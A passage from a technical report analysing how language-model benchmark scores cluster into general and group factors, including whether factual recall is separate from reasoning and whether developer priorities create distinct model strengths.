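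The general factor accounts for 65.6% of the total variance, with loadings from 0.64 to 0.96. The group loadings average 0.50. If these group loadings belong to the six tests designed for knowledge and reading, the general factor accounts for about 84% of the common variance. Ilić and Gignac also report that the general factor explains 94% of the variance in a total score (omega hierarchical). Their loadings and correlations imply at most 87% for a plain sum of standardized scores, so they may have weighted the tests differently.

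One of the mathematics sets has the highest general loading. Ilić and Gignac compare this with human data, in which arithmetic is often a strong indicator of general intelligence. The structure of their model offers a simpler explanation, because most of the tests without a group factor are mathematics tests. Tests without a group factor do much to define the general factor, as MMLU does for Krakauer's five benchmarks. A separate mathematics factor might have lowered the mathematics tests' general loadings.

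The knowledge and reading factor could also reflect test difficulty. Average scores on its six tests range from 50% to 74%, while those on the five mathematics tests range from 18% to 43%. The analysis used ordinary correlations between percentage scores, which do not correct for differences in difficulty.

Ilić and Gignac call their general factor "artificial general ability" rather than "artificial general intelligence". In their view, an intelligence test must present new problems, and language models may have learned a great deal about the material in these tests during training. High scores might therefore reflect achievement, as scores on a school exam do, rather than intelligence. They also point out that language models make mistakes that people with fairly low ability would avoid, and that the tests include no spatial problems. They leave open whether the factor reflects intelligence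 or achievement. Factor analysis could not settle this, because achievement tests would also correlate with one another if some models had learned more than others.

### Why a good fit is weak evidence

A bifactor model always fits the correlations at least as well as the higher-order model it contains, because it can reproduce the same loadings. Its extra loadings can also fit chance features of the data. *The Bifactor Model Fits Better Than the Higher-Order Model* found that, on batteries of human mental tests, the bifactor model fit better in 164 of 166 chi-square comparisons. A better bifactor fit on another dataset would therefore be unsurprising.

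*Why Do Bi-Factor Models Outperform Higher-Order g Factor Models?* uses simulations to examine three explanations for the bifactor model's better fit. The first is that the bifactor model is true, and the second is that the measures of fit are biased towards it. The third is that abilities affect one another directly in a network, as in mutualism, and the bifactor model merely approximates the result better than the higher-order model does.

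Analysts can check whether a flexible model overfits by testing it on data they did not use to fit it. They can also shuffle the benchmarks among the groups and see whether the fit gets worse.

### Six structures for one leaderboard

In *AI Cartography*, Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2026) applied both checks to individual answers from more than 4,000 models on the Open LLM Leaderboard. The six benchmarks were GPQA, MMLU-Pro, the hardest level of MATH, IFEval, BIG-Bench Hard (a set of varied reasoning tasks) and MuSR (long stories, such as murder mysteries, that require multi-step reasoning). In each of 400 rounds, they drew a small set of questions from every benchmark and fitted six rival structures. Each group factor represents one benchmark, so that benchmark's questions provide enough information to identify the factor.

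The CFI measures how well each structure reproduces the correlations between questions. The last column gives the probability, on held-out data, that the fitted model rates a randomly chosen correct answer as more likely to be correct than a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing would give 0.50.

| Structure | CFI | CFI with questions shuffled among benchmarks | Held-out prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
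| Unrelated benchmark factors | 0.34 | 0.11 | 0.90 |
| One general factor | 0.76 | Unaffected | 0.87 |
| Higher-order | 0.80 | 0.78 | 0.89 |
| Correlated benchmark factors, no general factor | 0.80 | 0.78 | 0.55 |
| Bifactor | 0.84 | 0.80 | 0.91 |
| Bifactor with correlated benchmark factors | 0.89 | 0.87 | 0.58 |

Hardy and colleagues prefer the ordinary bifactor model. It beat all four simpler structures in every round and predicted held-out answers best, though by only 0.01 over the model with unrelated benchmark factors. The correlated bifactor model fit the correlations even better but predicted held-out answers little better than chance, a typical sign of overfitting.

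The bifactor model has a CFI 0.083 higher than the model with one general factor, but a little under half of that gain remains when the questions are assigned to benchmarks at random. Much of the improvement therefore comes from the bifactor model's flexibility, which weakens the case for the group factors. Hardy and colleagues conclude that benchmark labels only partly explain what is left after removing the general factor. They also find that every structure underestimates how strongly questions from different benchmarks are related.

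The questions measure some group factors more precisely than others. Reliability, the share of variation in a factor score that is not noise, is 0.85 for the general factor, 0.68 for IFEval and 0.62 for MATH, but between 0.25 and 0.29 for the other four benchmarks. More questions would raise these figures. Models also average only 30% on GPQA, where guessing would score 25%, so most of their scores provide little information about graduate-level reasoning.

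The study is a poor test of whether MATH and GPQA cluster together, because its preferred model assumes that their group factors are unrelated. The correlated version allows a link between the factors, but it predicts too poorly for its estimates to be trusted.

The factors still make a practical difference. When Hardy and colleagues ranked models by the general factor, after adjusting for size, training type and contributor, only one model from the leaderboard's top 1% stayed in the top 1%, although about 90% stayed in the top 10%. They also found a possible trade-off that does not depend on subtracting a component. Models run with a chat template, the formatting used for conversations, scored 1.82 units higher on the IFEval factor and 1.03 lower on the MuSR factor. The MuSR estimate was much less stable, and the comparison is observational, so something else about these models could explain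 the difference.

Hardy and colleagues acknowledge that bifactor models tend to exaggerate the general factor in human data, and that nobody has studied whether this also happens with language models.

### Removing model size instead of the first component

A general factor may partly reflect size, since larger models tend to do better on most tests. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2025) examined this with 4,395 models from the same leaderboard and 19 tasks from BIG-Bench Hard, such as counting objects, detecting sarcasm and tracking objects that people swap. For each task, Kearns fitted an S-shaped curve of accuracy against the logarithm of the number of parameters, with a lower limit for guessing. He then correlated the models' distances from these curves between tasks.

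The average rank correlation between tasks fell from 0.64 to 0.48, and only a few correlations became slightly negative. If 19 tasks loaded equally on a first component, subtracting that component would have lowered the average to about −0.06.

Removing the effect of model size, like detrending, leaves some general differences between language models. Two models of the same size can differ in the amount and quality of their training data, and the better-trained one will tend to do better on most tasks. So a positive correlation between two tasks after removing size is not enough to show a group factor. The analyst has to look for pairs of tasks that correlate more than the rest, or also include a general factor in the statistical model.

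In Hardy and colleagues' data, a tenfold increase in parameters raises the general factor by 1.05 units and the MMLU-Pro factor by 0.52, but changes the other five group factors by no more than 0.13 in either direction. Adjusting for model size would therefore remove part of the general factor and part of the MMLU-Pro factor, but leave the other five mostly intact.

Kearns argues that the general factor found by Ilić and Gignac is best explained as a proxy for size, but his results do not support so strong a claim. After adjusting for size, the first eigenvalue falls from 11.70 to 9.34, so the first component still captures 49% of the variance across the 19 tasks, down from 62%. Ilić and Gignac found a correlation of 0.54 between size and their general factor, so size explains 29% of the factor's variance in a linear model.

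Kearns also compared four versions of a five-factor model, with and without size as a predictor and with and without a transformation that straightens the S-shaped curves. Parallel analysis of the unadjusted scores had suggested five factors. In the version with neither change, one factor explained 72% of the common variance. In the version with both, the three largest factors explained 41%, 36% and 14%.

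Straightening the scores, rather than including size, seems to have broken up the dominant factor. Kearns attributes the loss to size, but the model with straightened scores and no size has almost the same factors, at 41%, 37% and 14%. General ability may also still appear in the correlations between the factors, which the model allows.

The straightened model without size also fits slightly better, with a CFI of 0.984 against 0.978, but adding size improves two criteria that balance fit against complexity. This improvement shows that size helps predict the scores, but not that the general factor consists only of size.

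Kearns interprets the three main factors by their tasks. The first covers simple counting and parsing, such as reading a table of penguins. The second covers tasks that require a sense of meaning, such as recognizing sarcasm and humorous misspellings of names. The third covers tracking changes over several steps. Each successive factor begins to rise at a larger model size, so the factors also run roughly from easy to hard. Difficulty may therefore still influence the factors despite the straightened scores.

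The best test of these factors is whether they predict new tasks. Kearns held out each of the 19 tasks in turn, estimated the factors from the other 18, and used the weaker 80% of models to predict the scores of the strongest 20%. His model had an average squared error of 1.16, compared with 1.47 for principal components, the method of Ruan and colleagues, and 3.56 for size alone. It beat principal components on 12 of the 19 tasks, but the difference was not statistically significant (*p* = 0.64). About 70% of the average advantage came from one task, working out when a person could have gone somewhere.

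The larger gap is between size alone and the other two methods. Scores on other tasks are much better predictors than parameter count, as one would expect if models of similar size differ in general ability.

### Four axes from a mostly empty matrix

Leaderboards have complete data but mainly cover small, openly available models. A four-axis version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, from September 2026, includes the strongest systems, but only 6% of its score matrix is filled, and the average test-taker has about six scores. The test-takers also include groups of people, from average adults to committees of experts.

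The statistical model assigns each test-taker four abilities, and each benchmark four positive loadings, a difficulty and a fixed score for guessing. It multiplies each ability by the matching loading, adds the results and uses an S-shaped curve to convert the total into a score. It has no separate general factor, so general ability has to appear in all four abilities at once. The method is Bayesian, so it combines the scores with prior assumptions and produces a range of plausible values for every ability.

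Without extra assumptions, repeated runs on the same scores produced two different sets of axes. The developers then required groups of people with more expertise to be placed at least as high on every axis as groups with less, but the results still differed between runs. The runs produced a single set of axes only after the developers added a mild expectation that each release in a model family improves on the last. Even then, four of the ten runs placed the human groups and 18 models differently. With three axes, the results again differed between runs.

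| Axis | Benchmarks that define it |
|---|---|
| Fluid intelligence | ARC-AGI and ARC-AGI-2 (abstract puzzles), VPCT (a visual physics test) |
| Scientific knowledge and reasoning | GPQA science subsets, tests of hazardous biology and chemistry, FrontierMath |
| Agentic capabilities | SWE-Bench Pro (software repair), Remote Labor Index (freelance work), GBAEval |
| Legacy question answering | OpenBookQA, BoolQ, the AI2 version of ARC |

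Four axes predict left-out scores far better than one, though this does not establish that these four are the right ones. The measure is the logarithm of the probability density that each version gave to the left-out scores, summed over all scores. Four axes gained about 1,000 units over one, with a standard error of 33, and about 190 over three. The two ordering assumptions contributed only about 107. Most of the gain therefore comes from the additional axes, while the assumptions mainly determine which axes the runs settle on.

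Part of the gain may come from including people as well as language models. Most people find the abstract puzzles easy and do badly on GPQA, whereas many models show the opposite pattern, so no single scale can describe both. The advantage of four axes could be smaller if only language models were compared.

The legacy axis may reflect age as much as ability. Developers last ran its most typical benchmarks on models from mid-2024 or earlier, so current systems' positions on it come from the prior assumptions. The science axis is more relevant to Krakauer's reasoning cluster because it combines graduate science with very hard mathematics. But it also includes tests that depend heavily on specialist facts, so a high position on it could come from knowledge, reasoning or both.

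## Whether knowledge recall is a separate ability

Of the five benchmarks that Krakauer analyzed, MMLU comes closest to a test of knowledge, and it is also the one he calls isolated. His loadings suggest that MMLU loads so heavily on the general factor that little is left to correlate with the other benchmarks once that factor is removed. Its isolation therefore may not mean that knowing facts is a separate ability.

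### Two ways to be isolated

A component's share of a benchmark's variance is the component's own variance multiplied by the square of the benchmark's loading. The first component has a variance of 4.50, and MMLU's loading on it is 0.46, so the share is

4.50 × 0.46² = 0.95

The general factor accounts for about 95% of the variance in MMLU scores. The other 5% includes measurement error and differences in prompting as well as any special ability. The standard deviation of this remainder is about 0.22 times that of the scores, so if the models' MMLU scores had a standard deviation of eight points, the remainders would typically be under two points. Differences in how developers run the test could easily produce gaps of that size.

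A test of a separate ability would also look isolated. Suppose four tests correlate at 0.87 with one another, and a fifth, a pure memory test, correlates at only 0.3 with each of them. The first component then accounts for 17% of the memory test's variance, and all four of its residual correlations are −0.30. The residual correlations alone don't distinguish this case from MMLU's, so we have to look at the loadings. The memory test would have a loading of 0.21 on the first component and would dominate the second, whereas MMLU's loading on the second component is only 0.04.

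Detrending, which removes the effect of release dates but not the first component, supports the same reading. MMLU's detrended correlations with the other four tests are all between 0.76 and 0.79. The four pairs of a reasoning test and an execution test average only about 0.56, judging by Krakauer's mean for all ten pairs.

### Why MMLU is a weak test of recall

MMLU's position would be weak evidence about factual memory even with a larger sample, because the test measures memory poorly. Its questions come with four options, so a model only has to recognize the right answer. *Memory vs. Context?* (2026) compared recognition with recall, using 2,146 prompts per model about facts such as who wrote a book or founded a company. Some small models almost never produced the right name in certain categories, but every model chose the right name over a random wrong one at least half the time in every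 category. Guessing would average 50%, so the lowest of these scores aren't evidence of knowledge. But if the models had only been guessing, some scores should have fallen below 50%.

Many MMLU questions require reasoning as well as knowledge, and some require almost only reasoning. Researchers who want to test knowledge with MMLU therefore have to use only part of it. For the training experiments described below, Roberts and colleagues kept only the subjects in which a model needs prior knowledge to answer accurately.

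Progress on MMLU doesn't seem to come from memorizing more facts either. Li (2026), in *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, points out that a 7-billion-parameter model from 2026 matches a 70-billion-parameter model from 2023 on MMLU. Better training can teach a small model to work out more answers, but it is less clear how training could make the model store ten times as many facts per parameter.

Faulty questions and saturation add to the problem. The curve Krakauer fitted to the best MMLU scores levels off at 94%. Wrong answer keys and ambiguous questions could explain this ceiling, though the curve was fitted to only seven points. Leading models now have little room to improve on MMLU-Pro as well. *DeepSeek V4*, a summary of the Chinese developer's technical report, lists six leading models from the first half of 2026 with MMLU-Pro scores between 86% and 91%. The same models score between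 37% and 76% on SimpleQA Verified, which asks short factual questions without answer options.

Models with similar MMLU-Pro scores can differ widely in factual recall. Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro score within half a point of each other on both MMLU-Pro and GPQA Diamond, but DeepSeek V4 Pro scores 57.9% on SimpleQA Verified and Kimi K2.6 scores only 36.9%.

### Wrong answers and abstentions

SimpleQA, which OpenAI released in 2024, consists of questions with a single short answer. A grader marks each response as correct, incorrect or not attempted. The usual measures are accuracy (correct answers as a share of all questions), accuracy on attempted questions, and an F-score, which is the harmonic mean of the two. *SimpleQA Verified* (2025) removed erroneous and ambiguous questions from SimpleQA and reports the same measures.

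*AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025), from Artificial Analysis, is larger and more specialized. Its 6,000 questions, which GPT-5 wrote from authoritative sources, cover 42 topics in fields such as law, health and software engineering. One question is which Arkansas county contained the 79-acre farm in a 1963 court case (Faulkner County), and another is who first proposed the "fake barns" thought experiment in philosophy (Carl Ginet). The models have no search tools and are told that admitting ignorance is better than giving a wrong answer.

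The main score, the Omniscience Index, is the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of incorrect ones. Abstentions and partly correct answers count as zero. The hallucination rate is the share of incorrect answers among all responses that were not correct, including abstentions and partly correct answers.

An invented example with 100 questions shows how far these measures can diverge:

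| | Model P | Model Q |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 40 | 36 |
| Incorrect | 60 | 14 |
| Not attempted | 0 | 50 |
| Accuracy | 40% | 36% |
| Accuracy on attempted questions | 40% | 72% |
| F-score | 0.40 | 0.48 |
| Hallucination rate | 100% | 22% |
| Omniscience Index | −20 | +22 |

Model P knows slightly more, or guesses luckily, but Model Q is far ahead on the index because it abstains when unsure. If there are no partly correct answers to complicate matters, the index depends on only two quantities, accuracy *A* and hallucination rate *H*:

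index = *A* − *H*(100 − *A*) / 100

Using the index as a measure of knowledge in a score matrix would therefore also measure caution, so any factor that emerged could reflect either one. Accuracy measures recall better, but caution affects it too, because a model that declines to answer gets no credit for what it might have recalled. Li found that refusals can lower the measured knowledge of heavily safety-tuned models by tens of percentage points.

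Models differ in both accuracy and hallucination rate. Among the 36 that Jackson and colleagues tested, Grok 4 and GPT-5 shared the highest accuracy, 39%, but their hallucination rates were 64% and 81% respectively. Claude 4.1 Opus had an accuracy of 36% and the highest index score, 4.8. Only three models scored above zero, which is the score a model would get by refusing every question.

Scores have since risen a great deal. On Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, an October 2026 version that drops questions that had become too easy, Claude Fable 5.1 has the highest accuracy (68%), Gemini 4 Argon has the lowest hallucination rate (4%), and Gemini 4 Carbon has the highest index score. Across 86 models, index scores on the public and private questions correlate at 0.991. The test is therefore very consistent, and noise in it is unlikely to explain any weak correlation between its scores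 and those on other benchmarks.

### Recall and model size

A fact such as a founding year can't be worked out from general principles, so a model has to store it. Li points out that identifying an institution's founding year among the roughly 500 years between 1500 and 2025 takes about nine bits of information. Earlier research estimated that language models can store roughly two to four bits per parameter. A small model should therefore run out of room for obscure facts however well its developers train it.

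To test this, Li wrote 1,400 questions at seven levels of obscurity. Some ask when a university or museum was founded, and others ask for a computer scientist's field and one verifiable detail of that person's work. Across 93 open models, from 135 million to 1.6 trillion parameters, accuracy rose with the logarithm of model size (R² of 0.910, a correlation of 0.95). For mixture-of-experts models, the total number of parameters predicted recall better than the number active for each word (R² of 0.67 against 0.41). This fits the storage explanation, because facts can be stored anywhere in the network.

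The method partly explains the close fit. The largest model in the sample has about 12,000 times as many parameters as the smallest, and such a wide range strengthens almost any correlation with size. Li also dropped questions that a weaker reference model answered correctly and a stronger one got wrong. This helps remove ambiguous questions, but it favors questions on which larger models do better. Even so, when a model's size is estimated from its recall, the 90% interval runs from about a third of the estimate to three times the estimate, so models of similar size can differ considerably in recall.

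The comparison over time is more informative about whether recall is a separate ability. If models had become more efficient at storing facts as quickly as they did at other skills, accuracy at a given model size should have risen by about 15 percentage points a year. Among 100 open models with known release dates, Li found a rise of 1.6 points a year, which was not statistically distinguishable from zero. Better training methods have raised reasoning scores at a fixed model size but have apparently done little for recall of rare facts.

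Recall seems to depend on the subject as well as on model size. In *Predictable Confabulations*, Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026) had models list ten scholarly references on each of 24 topics and checked whether the publications existed and had the stated titles, authors and dates. The topics ranged from fields with millions of publications to specialties with fewer than 50. In 16 models from four families, size and the number of publications on a topic together explained 60% of the variance in the quality of the references. The researchers use the number of publications as a stand-in for how often a topic appears in training data, but they can't separate how often a model saw a fact from how many facts there were to learn.

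The leading model on AA-Omniscience also differs by subject. Claude 4.1 Opus led in law, software engineering and the humanities, GPT-5.1 in business, and Grok 4 in health and science. These rankings use the index, which combines knowledge with caution, but they still give some reason to doubt that knowledge is a single dimension on which every factual test would load equally.

Jackson and colleagues likewise found that accuracy rose with size among open models. But hallucination rates did not fall consistently with size, and some small models, such as the 9-billion-parameter Nemotron Nano, scored higher on the index than larger ones. Factual knowledge and the ability to detect its limits seem to be different things in language models.

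### Where reasoning and recall come apart

The clearest examples are small models trained to reason at length before they answer. One is Alibaba's Qwen3.8 27B, released in August 2026, which has 27 billion parameters. According to Artificial Analysis' *Qwen3.8 27B*, it scores 90.5% on GPQA Diamond and 79.8% on the command-line test Terminal-Bench 2.1. Its accuracy on AA-Omniscience v1.1 is only 17.3%.

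DeepSeek V4 Pro has almost the same GPQA score, 90.1%, with about 1.7 trillion parameters. Willison (2026) notes in *Qwen 3.8 27B scores 52 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index* that an August version of DeepSeek's model was only one point ahead of Qwen on that general index. The two models differ much more in recall. Artificial Analysis (2026) gave the April version of DeepSeek V4 Pro an Omniscience Index of −10 and a hallucination rate of 94%, which imply an accuracy of about 43% under the formula above. That figure comes from the older version of AA-Omniscience, and its easier questions account for part of the 26-point gap.

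The same pair shows why the index is a poor measure of knowledge. Qwen's hallucination rate is 29%, which gives it an index of about −6. It scores higher than DeepSeek V4 Pro because it abstains much more often, even though it took the harder version and answered far fewer questions correctly.

Comparing two versions of one model avoids the problem of size. Artificial Analysis (2026) tested DeepSeek V4 Flash before and after a July update that left it at 284 billion parameters. Its rating on GDPval-AA, a set of practical work tasks, rose from 1189 to 1559. On the usual Elo scale, that gap means judges would prefer the newer version's work about nine times in ten. Accuracy on AA-Omniscience stayed at 37%, while the hallucination rate fell by 11 points to 84%. The update improved the model's practical work and made it somewhat more cautious, but did not measurably increase its knowledge.

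Recall and general ability can also rise together. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that accuracy on AA-Omniscience rose from 33% to 46% between Kimi K2.6 and its successor K3, while the general index rose by 13 points. The hallucination rate also rose, from 39% to 51%. Examples like these show that the scores can move independently, but not how strongly they correlate across models.

Jackson and colleagues conclude that overall intelligence does not reliably predict embedded knowledge. They don't give a correlation, and their chart compares general intelligence with the Omniscience Index, not with accuracy. Two of their examples, MiniMax M2 and gpt-oss-120b, scored poorly on the index because they hallucinated often. The comparison is therefore better evidence that caution is separate from general ability than that recall is separate from it.

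The six models in *DeepSeek V4* have scores on both SimpleQA Verified and Chinese SimpleQA, a similar test in Chinese. This report calculated the rough correlations below from the published scores, with and without Gemini 3.1 Pro, which has by far the highest SimpleQA Verified score.

| Pair | All six models | Without Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA Verified and Chinese SimpleQA | 0.94 | 0.92 |
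| SimpleQA Verified and MMLU-Pro | 0.83 | 0.41 |
| SimpleQA Verified and GPQA Diamond | 0.64 | 0.31 |
| MMLU-Pro and GPQA Diamond | 0.80 | 0.69 |

The two recall tests remain correlated while their correlations with the other tests weaken, as would happen if recall formed a group factor. But a correlation of 0.64 among six models has a 95% interval from about −0.36 to 0.96. GPQA Diamond is also nearly saturated. At a score of 90%, its 198 questions give a standard error of about two points, and the six scores have a standard deviation of only 2.8. Perhaps half of the variation between these models on GPQA is noise, which would weaken its correlation with any other test. The two recall tests also share a format, which could strengthen the correlation between them.

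Reasoning also appears to help models retrieve facts. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026) distinguished facts that a model has not stored from facts it has stored but fails to produce. Frontier models such as GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro had stored 95% to 98% of the facts tested. They failed to recall 26% to 34% of the facts directly, but only 11% to 12% when they could think first. So a recall score partly measures how well a model retrieves what it has stored, which training in reasoning may improve.

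These facts must have been much easier than the questions in AA-Omniscience, on which GPT-5 scored 39%. The two results are compatible if storage limits the recall of obscure facts and retrieval limits the recall of familiar ones. In the Gemma 3 family, the limit shifted from storage to retrieval as the models grew. Between 1 billion and 27 billion parameters, the share of facts not stored fell from 85% to 23%, and retrieval failures made up more of the remaining errors.

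### Training experiments with a fixed budget

Comparisons of finished models can't isolate the effect of size because developers change many other things along with it. Roberts, Chatterji and colleagues (2025), in *Compute Optimal Scaling of Skills*, trained their own models to find out whether knowledge and reasoning need different amounts of capacity and data. They used programming as a stand-in for reasoning, which is harder to define.

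Training a language model takes roughly six operations per parameter for each token, a short piece of text that the model reads. With a fixed compute budget, a larger model must therefore read fewer tokens. At the smallest budget in the study, 6 × 10¹⁸ operations, a model with 100 million parameters can read 10 billion tokens, while one with 400 million can read only 2.5 billion. Roberts and colleagues trained models with 40 million to 8 billion parameters at nine budgets, the largest 500 times the smallest. For each budget, they looked for the size at which a model gave the highest probability to the correct answers.

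One study divided 19 datasets into two groups, using one to form hypotheses and the other to test them. The knowledge datasets included TriviaQA and selected parts of MMLU, and the programming datasets included HumanEval. In both groups, the best model size for knowledge questions was larger than the size recommended by the standard scaling rule Meta used for Llama 3. The best size for programming was smaller, which left more of the compute budget for training text.

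This difference could have come from the training data, which was 58% knowledge-rich text and 20% code. To test this, Roberts and colleagues varied the share of knowledge text from 22% to 85% and the share of code from 11% to more than 80%, and trained 16 models on each mixture. The best model size for a skill increased with the share of text relevant to it. But when the shares were equal, knowledge still needed more parameters than programming, and the best size for knowledge grew faster as its share increased. The best sizes for the two skills were equal only when the data contained about 2.1 times as much code as knowledge text.

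The researchers suggest that code is easier to compress than knowledge. A programming rule applies to many problems, while a date or a name is useful only for questions about it. This agrees with Li's finding that recall at a given model size has hardly improved over time, although the two studies used very different methods.

The experiment suggests a possible cause of a group factor in benchmark correlations. Two models with the same training budget could have different strengths if one had more parameters and the other was trained on more text. The larger model would do relatively well on every knowledge test, and the other on every programming test. The knowledge tests would then correlate positively with one another after the general factor is removed.

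The size of this effect in commercial models is unknown. Roberts and colleagues varied the data mixture only at the smallest budget because repeating the experiment at every budget would have required more than a thousand additional models. Their knowledge results were noisier than their programming results, and one of their knowledge datasets, SQuAD, was designed to test reading, with the answers in a supplied passage. They did not test competition mathematics or models with later training in reasoning, and they acknowledge that other kinds of reasoning may behave differently from code.

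### Is the knowledge factor just size?

The storage account is compatible with a knowledge factor, since differences in model size could produce the factor. The disagreement is over whether scores on recall tests would still correlate with each other after controlling for both general ability and size.

Model size correlates only moderately with general ability, at 0.54 in the study by Ilić and Gignac. If recall correlates with size at 0.95, as in Li's data, and is connected to general ability only through size, recall and general ability should correlate at about 0.51 (0.95 × 0.54). The general factor would then account for roughly a quarter of the variance in recall, compared with 95% for MMLU in Krakauer's sample. This estimate is rough because it combines two different sets of models, but it shows that a strong effect of size could leave much of the variance in recall for a knowledge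 factor to explain.

Hardy and colleagues found that the MMLU-Pro factor was the only group factor in their leaderboard data that rose clearly with model size. Ilić and Gignac reported a combined knowledge and reading factor, but it is less helpful for judging whether knowledge recall is a separate ability because its tests were all multiple choice.

Changes in how developers build models may explain why recall did not stand out earlier. In 2023 and 2024, a stronger model was usually a larger one, so recall and reasoning rose together and a single factor could describe both. By 2026, developers could raise reasoning scores substantially without adding parameters, as Qwen3.8 27B and DeepSeek V4 Flash show. Recall should correlate less strongly with the general factor in a sample with many such models.

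There is fairly strong evidence that recall can vary separately from reasoning, but only weak evidence for a knowledge factor that model size doesn't explain. Smith and colleagues' results by topic suggest that training data could contribute to such a factor. A direct test would need at least three recall benchmarks with accuracy scores, several reasoning benchmarks, and a few hundred open models of known size from many families. An analyst could fit a bifactor model with and without size as a predictor and check whether the recall benchmarks still formed a group when size was included.

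A new version of the academic test Humanity's Last Exam allows a simpler check, because its 1,000 questions are divided equally between reasoning and knowledge. If the knowledge half correlated more strongly with AA-Omniscience than the reasoning half did, test format would be a less likely explanation, since both halves belong to the same exam. The analyst would still have to check that the two halves were equally difficult.

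### What search tools change

These results concern models that answer from memory. *SimpleQA Verified* reports nearly perfect scores when models can use tools such as web search. With such tools, the 39-point range among the six models in *DeepSeek V4* would almost disappear, and so would any correlation between recall and other tests. The remaining variation would reflect how well the models searched and read, which has more to do with carrying out a procedure than with storing facts.

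A score matrix that combines results with and without search could therefore contain an artificial factor. If some developers reported SimpleQA scores with search and others without, web access would cause the largest differences between models. The same models might also have used tools on other benchmarks, which would then appear to form a group with SimpleQA.

Stored knowledge is still useful when a model can search. Jackson and colleagues argue that a model needs some background to search efficiently, for example to recognize what an acronym means in context, and that a model with more knowledge can avoid unnecessary searches. Artificial Analysis' *Capability Indexes Methodology* gives unaided recall 25% to 30% of the weight in each of its six professional indexes, and five of the six give reasoning a separate weight. These weights are judgments about what professional work requires,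 and may overstate the value of recall for someone whose model can look up the answer.

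## Developer specialization, selection and training trade-offs

Developers' priorities, as well as limits on how many facts a model can store, can make its strengths diverge. A company that invests heavily in coding will tend to produce models that code better than expected from their general level. Selection alone can also make unrelated skills look opposed, because a score matrix includes only models good enough for someone to release and test. Training might also improve one skill by damaging another, which would be the kind of trade-off Krakauer describes.

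### A component that separates Claude from GPT

Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* shows the influence of developers most clearly. Greg Burnham, Epoch AI's head of benchmarks, wrote it after Google released Gemini 3 in November 2025. He analyzed the scores behind the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which then combined 39 benchmarks, but kept only benchmarks from 2023 or later and models with at least eight scores. He converted the scores to logits, then estimated each missing score from the five nearest neighbors, the cases with the most similar results.

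The first principal component captures about half the variance, and its published weights are all positive. Krakauer's captures 90%, but Burnham's benchmarks are much more varied and include tests of vision and computer use. In a parallel analysis, Burnham found that the second component was borderline significant and the rest were consistent with noise. These are the second component's largest weights:

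| Benchmark | What it tests | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| TheAgentCompany | Office work in a simulated software company | +0.42 |
| OSUniverse | Operating a desktop computer | +0.37 |
| OSWorld | Operating a desktop computer | +0.35 |
| Factorio Learning Environment | Building factories in a video game | +0.33 |
| VideoMME | Questions about videos | −0.35 |
| VPCT | Visual physics puzzles | −0.28 |
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | Research-level mathematics | −0.26 |

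The tests with positive weights are agentic, meaning the model has to carry out a series of actions. They account for 54% of the squared weights, the two vision tests for 20%, and FrontierMath Tier 4 for only 7%. The component is therefore much better evidence of a contrast between agentic tasks and vision than between agentic tasks and mathematics.

Burnham struggled to name this combination until a colleague said "it's Claude". The five highest-scoring models on the component are all Anthropic's, from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Claude Opus 4. The five lowest are all OpenAI's: GPT-5, o4-mini, GPT-4o-mini and two versions of GPT-4o. Test difficulty is unlikely to be the main explanation, because a difficulty factor would give similar scores to models of similar strength, and GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet are at opposite ends despite being close rivals in 2024.

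The component may reflect only a few decisions at one company, because the five Claude models are not independent observations. Burnham's method could also make these models look more similar than they are. It fills in a model's missing scores from its nearest neighbors, which for a Claude model are probably often other Claude models.

### One deep ability or many separate investments

Burnham uses the component to ask why one dimension explains so much of the variation, and he describes two possible worlds. In the "deep" world, a single ability determines how well a model does on seemingly unrelated tasks, and developers can only raise that ability. In the "contingent" world, abilities are separate and each needs its own work, but developers improve them all at once because customers want models that can do many things. Benchmark scores would look much the same in both worlds.

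Both specialized and general training have precedents in AI. AlphaGo played Go better than any human but could do nothing else. Early large language models learned to predict ordinary web text and then beat specialized systems on many language tasks.

Burnham counts the Claude component as slight evidence for the contingent world, because Anthropic's focus on agentic coding did not also make its models exceptional at advanced mathematics. He finds stronger evidence in how heavily developers spend on specialized training data for particular industries, although they might do so even if skills transferred well. A better test would be to check whether scores on an unusual benchmark that no developer had prepared for correlated with the general factor. But outsiders don't know what is in the training data, so they can't tell which benchmarks are unusual for a model.

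If group factors mostly reflect what companies chose to pay for, they should differ between developers and change when a company's priorities change, perhaps within a year. A division that came from the transformer itself, as Krakauer proposes for reasoning and execution, should last much longer.

### Separate indices for mathematics and software

Epoch AI now publishes single-domain versions of its index, which make these differences easier to follow. According to *Domain-specific ECI*, the mathematics version keeps each benchmark's S-shaped curve, with its difficulty and slope, from the general index and re-estimates only the models' capabilities, using their mathematics scores alone. It chooses the capability values that minimize the squared differences between predicted and actual scores, with a small penalty on extreme values.

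Suppose a mathematics benchmark has a difficulty of 150 and a slope of 0.1. A model with a general index of 150 should score 50% on it. If the model scores 62%, the curve gives a capability of 155, because 1 / (1 + exp(−0.1 × 5)) = 0.62. The model's mathematics capability is therefore five points above its general index.

The domain indices always compare a model with other language models, so a mathematics index above the general one doesn't mean that mathematics is easier for the model than other subjects. The method also can't show whether mathematics is improving faster than software across the industry, because Epoch AI scales every domain to rise at the same overall pace as the general index.

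The scaling fixes Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150 in every domain, so each model's domain indices are equal. Yet the two models probably have different strengths, because they are at opposite ends of Burnham's second component. If Claude 3.5 Sonnet's unscaled software value were 133 and GPT-5's were 148, the scaling would stretch 15 points into 20 and raise the software index of every model stronger than GPT-5. Comparing two models within one domain is therefore safer than comparing one model's indices across domains.

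Estimates of a model's capability in a domain also have measurement error. Epoch AI requires only two benchmark scores between 5% and 95% to make one. To estimate the uncertainty, it repeatedly resamples the model's scores and refits the capability. With only two scores, half of the resamples contain the same score twice, so the interval is very rough. Even on the general index, Epoch AI gives GPT-5.5 Pro a 90% interval from 159.0 to 164.9, or about three points on either side of its score.

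### How long a developer's specialty lasts

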